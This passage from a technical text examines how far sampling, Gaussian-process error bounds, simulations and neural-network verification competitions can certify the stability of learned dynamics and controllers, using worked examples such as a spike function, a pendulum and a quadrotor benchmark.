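p ≥ ln(200)/(2 × 0.01²) ≈ 26,500.

This number of samples does not depend on the number of state variables, whereas the number of points in a grid grows exponentially with it. If we only need a lower bound on μ, about 23,000 samples are enough. If every sample passes, 459 are enough to conclude that μ is at least 99%, because if μ were smaller, 459 samples in a row would pass less than 1% of the time.

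The meaning of μ depends on what each sample tests. If we draw random states and check whether the network's error is within the MPC controller's tolerance, the result is a claim about the fraction of states that meet the tolerance, and we cannot use it in the perturbation inequality. In the spike example, this test would pass about 99.9% of the time.

If each sample is instead a whole trajectory from a random starting state, μ is the proportion of starting states from which the controller works. In the spike example, about a quarter of the samples would now fail the test. Hertneck and colleagues guarantee, with confidence 1 − δ, that the controller is stable and satisfies its constraints for at least a chosen fraction of random starting states. This approach needs no perturbation inequality, because each test already includes the effect of every error along the trajectory. A finite trajectory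 can prove convergence only if it ends in a region where another argument applies, such as a sublevel set around the equilibrium.

This guarantee is weaker than a certified region of attraction. It does not identify which starting states fail, and these may all lie in one part of the domain. It also applies only to the distribution the samples came from. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent runs is 63%. States along one trajectory are not independent, so 265 trajectories of 100 steps count as 265 samples, not 26,500.

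The guarantee also depends on how trajectories are scored. By default, *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) gives each trajectory half a point for stability and half a point for satisfying the constraints, so an average score of 0.99 can still occur when 2% of trajectories are unstable.

Repeated testing also weakens the guarantee. If validation fails, Hertneck and colleagues increase p and test again, and if p reaches a limit, they retrain the network. *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023) describes a similar heuristic that trains networks on more and more trajectories until one passes. Each use of Hoeffding's inequality covers only one test. To keep an overall confidence of 99% over up to ten tests, each test needs a confidence of 99.9%, which raises the number of samples from 26,500 to about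 38,000. A retrained network also needs fresh samples.

### Unverified norm and noise bounds

Hoeffding's inequality needs no assumption about the smoothness of f, but the Gaussian-process bound depends on B, and an engineer who uses a wrong B can certify an unstable system. In the spike example, let the kernel be e^(−|x − y|) and the samples be noise-free and 0.02 apart, including 0.49 and 0.51. All of them miss the spike, so the predicted error is zero everywhere. At x = 0.5, σ is 0.1. An engineer who assumes B = 2 concludes that the error there is at most 0.2, less than the surrogate's inward speed of 0.5, and certifies that V decreases, but the true error is 0.6. Choosing a smaller δ would not help, because δ accounts only for the randomness of the noise.

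With the correct norm of 19, the bound at x = 0.5 would be 1.9 and the certificate would fail. Certifying that state would require samples about 0.0014 apart, close enough for one to land on the spike.

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in safe Bayesian optimization, where an algorithm such as SafeOpt tunes a controller through experiments and tries only settings that are safe according to the error bound. *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2024) notes that users normally replace the unknown norm with an estimated upper bound. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that it is unclear how to derive such a norm bound in practice, and that, to its authors' knowledge, no one has derived one from realistic prior knowledge in a practically relevant example. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*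 (2025) calls the assumption "a severe limitation" and reports experiments in which invalid norm bounds led to significant safety violations.

Samples can rule out a value of B but never confirm it, because they give a lower limit on the norm of g but, as with Lipschitz constants, no upper limit. For noise-free samples, the lower limit is √(yᵀK⁻¹y), the norm of the smoothest function through them. One more sample at x = 0.5 would raise this limit from 0 to about 6 and rule out B = 2.

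One option is to estimate the norm from data and add a safety margin. *PACSBO* (2024) does this, assuming only that the unknown function belongs to the RKHS of the chosen kernel. The paper notes that too high a bound makes the algorithm overly cautious and too low a bound may make it unsafe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) also over-estimates the norm from data and proves a safety guarantee for its algorithm. Samples alone cannot bound the norm from above, so any such guarantee also needs an assumption about which functions are likely to occur. That assumption may be easier to accept than a fixed number B.

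*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* proposes an alternative, an algorithm called LoSBO that bases safety on a Lipschitz constant alone. The Gaussian process only helps to choose informative experiments, so a wrong B can make the search inefficient but not unsafe. Engineers can sometimes derive a Lipschitz constant from physics, while an RKHS norm rarely has a physical meaning. When a Lipschitz constant is available, it is preferable as the basis for a stability proof, even if it gives a looser bound.

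The noise assumption has a similar weakness. Suppose a velocity sensor always reads 0.05 too high. More measurements reduce σ and the claimed error bound, but the prediction remains wrong by about 0.05. Repeated measurements with the same sensor cannot reveal this bias, but calibrating the sensor against a second instrument can. The proof can then include any remaining bias as a constant error, but it no longer establishes asymptotic stability.

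## What simulations and verification benchmarks show

Many papers on learned dynamics support their certificates with simulations or benchmark results. A simulation can disprove a certificate, but finitely many runs cannot prove that an inequality holds at infinitely many states. A benchmark result can be a proof, but only about the equations in the benchmark, which may be an approximation of the real system.

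### Refuting a certificate by simulation

One state where V increases along f disproves the claim that V decreases everywhere. One state where ‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖ exceeds ε disproves the error bound, and one trajectory that starts in a claimed region of attraction and settles elsewhere disproves the claim about that region. None of these counterexamples shows that the equilibrium is unstable.

Samples can also rule out a whole family of functions. *Learning Region of Attraction for Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2021) searches for a V that is quadratic in the current state and the next few predicted states, with an unknown coefficient matrix P. At any fixed state, the decrease condition is linear in P, so each sample excludes some matrices. If a finite number of samples excludes every matrix, this proves that no function of this form is valid. Otherwise, the method picks a matrix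 from the middle of the remaining set, and a verifier checks the resulting V at every state.

A simulated trajectory is an approximation, since the simulator advances in steps. In the earlier spike example, exact trajectories from the right stop at the spike, which is 0.002 wide. Euler's method with a time step of 0.01 moves the state by 0.005 per step near the spike, so the simulated trajectories usually jump over it and converge to the origin. With a time step of 0.0001, they stop at the spike, as the exact ones do.

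### Estimating how conservative a certificate is

Simulations can show how much of the true region of attraction a certificate misses. For the pendulum with tanh damping, the set V < 0.083 from the Taylor truncation theorem contains resting positions only up to an angle of 0.33. Simulations from rest at any larger angle below π would also converge, by the energy argument. The certificate therefore covers about a tenth of the resting positions that return to equilibrium.

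How loose a certified bound looks depends on which model errors we simulate. For the damped oscillator, the certified bound on the position is 2.7 times the offset that a constant acceleration error produces, but only 1.9 times the swing that the worst error produces.

The certified error bound for the chemical reactor's neural controller is more than fifty times the largest simulated error. The bound is probably very loose, but the simulations could also have missed the worst states.

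### A trajectory predictor that passed validation

The trajectory-prediction test by Mathiesen and colleagues compares testing and proof on the same network. The system is

dx₁/dt = −0.05x₁,  dx₂/dt = −(x₂ − x₁²),

with both variables between −0.5 and 0.5. The network encodes the initial state as a longer list of numbers, multiplies this list repeatedly by a learned matrix, and decodes each result into a predicted state. One evaluation gives the next 50 states at intervals of 0.02. These equations have an exact solution, so the verifier could compare every prediction with the true state.

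The mean squared validation error of 0.002 alone would allow up to 20% of the predictions to have errors above the tolerance of 0.1, because 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.002. The verifier certified 99.03% of the domain in 163 seconds. Its 29 counterexamples come from only two initial states, both near a corner. Each state produced several because the verifier counts every predicted coordinate separately. Mathiesen and colleagues note that training data often underrepresent corners.

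The validation error therefore understated the network's accuracy on most of the domain and did not reveal the problem in the corner. More random tests might have found it. If the errors exceeded 0.1 on the whole uncertified 0.97% of the domain, 500 random initial states would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one state with such an error. But the error can be at most 0.1 in most of an uncertified box. If it exceeded 0.1 on only a hundredth of the uncertified area, 10,000 random tests would have a 38% chance of missing every such state.

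Even a certificate for the whole domain would have helped little with a stability proof, because a tolerance of 0.1 is generally too loose to distinguish a system that converges from one that stands still. Over the 50 steps, x₁ shrinks by only 5%, so from a starting value of 0.5 it moves by 0.024, about a quarter of the tolerance.

### Sampling tools in the verification competitions

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition compares verifiers every year on a common set of problems. The organizers run each verifier on rented computers of equal cost, award 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, and deduct 150 for each wrong answer.

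SobolBox, one of the tools, looks for violations by evaluating a network at evenly spread points, then running an optimizer from the most promising ones. The cersyve benchmark contains 12 neural safety certificates, six true and six false, for control systems with two to six state variables. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that SobolBox refuted all six false certificates and proved none of the true ones, while α,β-CROWN settled all 12. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the same results for both tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

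SobolBox sometimes declares a property true because its search found no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2025 it declared 795 of 1,080 properties of sentence classifiers true. The organizers credited α,β-CROWN with counterexamples to 647 of the same 1,080 properties, so at least 362 of SobolBox's 795 answers conflict with a counterexample.

These classifiers have 30 inputs, too many for samples to cover. In 2026 SobolBox made no such claims about them. The organizers accepted 204 of its "true" answers on other benchmarks, 203 of them for networks with at most five inputs. Across all benchmarks, they counted two of its answers as wrong. Sampling can thus be quite reliable in low dimensions, but it can't prove a property without a bound on what happens between the samples.

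### The Lyapunov benchmark

Both competitions also included a benchmark for Lyapunov stability, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed. It concerns a quadrotor with six state variables that flies in a vertical plane. The team trained a controller and a function V with the method from *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*. They approximated the quadrotor's dynamics with a small ReLU network so that the problem contains no sines or cosines.

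Each of the 80 instances covers a ring of states c₁ < V(x) < c₂, with c₁ and c₂ chosen at random. The verifier must prove that the Lyapunov conditions hold throughout the ring or find a state that violates them. In 2026 it had about 27 seconds per instance.

| Year | Tool | Rings proved | Rings refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | α,β-CROWN | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN | 68 | 12 | 0 |
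| 2026 | Vibecheck | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| 2026 | NNV | 0 | 9 | 71 |
| 2026 | PyRAT | 0 | 8 | 72 |

In 2025 no other tool solved any instance. In 2026 Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, matched α,β-CROWN. NNV first searches simulated samples, which is probably how it found nine of the 12 violations. The table omits a sixth result because it consists only of errors. The organizers penalized the tool Agate for eight answers, and its developer reports a bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

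The second complete set of answers makes the proofs more credible. The organizers usually do not know the correct answers in advance and detect a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. In 2025 there was no other tool to check the 68 proofs against. In 2026 two separately written programs reported the same totals, and neither received a penalty on this benchmark.

Even for the network, the 68 proofs establish a region of attraction only if the proved rings cover every level of V between a small core and the region's boundary. Ladner and colleagues do not list the levels, so we cannot tell whether the rings leave gaps or where the 12 violations lie. Violations near the equilibrium might still allow practical stability in a large region, but violations farther out would limit the region's size.

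### From the network to the quadrotor

All of these proofs concern the ReLU network, not the quadrotor's equations. To transfer a proved ring to the quadrotor, we need an error bound ε for the network and a margin η by which V decreases throughout the ring. In discrete time, the condition is

η > L_Vε,

where L_V is a Lipschitz constant of V. For example, if V falls by at least 0.01 per step and L_V is 2, the network's error must be less than 0.005.

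The benchmark descriptions in the two competition reports give none of these three numbers. Each instance only tests whether a condition holds, so a proved ring could have a large margin or almost none. The results therefore show how well verifiers handle this kind of problem but do not certify the quadrotor.

We should be able to get the missing numbers. We could add a constant η to the decrease condition and raise it until the proof fails. We could get ε from certified linear models, since the quadrotor's equations are known. Only the tilt angle and the total thrust enter the standard equations nonlinearly, so the number of boxes should stay manageable.

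A direct proof might be even easier. α,β-CROWN supports trigonometric functions, so it can in principle check V against the quadrotor's own equations, without an error bound. The ReLU network lets verifiers that lack this support run the benchmark, but that isn't a reason for an engineer to use the network when certifying the quadrotor.

The cersyve benchmark has a similar limitation. Some of its control tasks have nonlinear dynamics, but its networks contain only linear and ReLU layers, which can generally only approximate smooth nonlinear dynamics. Its description in the competition reports gives no bound on the approximation error.

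### A certificate that includes the model error

Chen and colleagues had already included the model error in a proof of this kind in 2021. They extend a method for hybrid systems to dynamics of the form

f(x) = Ax + N(x) + w(x), with ‖w(x)‖ ≤ γ‖x‖ + δ,

where N is a ReLU network, A is the matrix of a stable linear system, and the norm is the maximum norm. The surrogate is f̂(x) = Ax + N(x). The bound on w combines a proportional error with a constant one, so it also covers a network that is slightly wrong at the origin.

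The verifier must prove

V(f̂(x) + w) − V(x) < 0

for every state x in the domain outside a small ball and every error w within the bound. It treats w as an unknown alongside x and searches for the worst combination with a mixed-integer quadratic program. This makes a Lipschitz constant of V unnecessary and accounts for the direction of the error, which the simpler condition η > L_Vε ignores. In the worst case, however, the computation grows exponentially.

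If the check succeeds, the largest sublevel set of V inside the domain is the certified region. Trajectories of the true system that start there reach the small ball in finitely many steps. They may leave the ball again, but they remain in the smallest sublevel set that contains every possible successor of a state in the ball. This sublevel set must lie inside the certified region.

In a one-dimensional example, let f̂(x) = 0.5x, V = x², γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.02. If we ignore the model error w, we conclude that every trajectory converges to the origin. With the error included, the next state can be as large as 0.6|x| + 0.02, so V is certain to decrease only for |x| > 0.05. Trajectories settle within 0.05 of the origin. This bound is exact because the error bound allows the system f(x) = 0.6x + 0.02, which has its equilibrium at 0.05. If δ were zero, the same V would prove asymptotic stability.

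The search for V is guaranteed to end if the set of valid matrices P contains a ball of some positive radius. The upper bound on the number of rounds grows with the cube of the number of variables in V and with the inverse square of that radius. The search may therefore take a long time if the valid matrices form a very thin set, and it may never end if none exist.

The theorem takes γ and δ as given. If they come from measurements at a finite number of states, the certificate needs the same assumptions about the states in between as any other sample-based bound.
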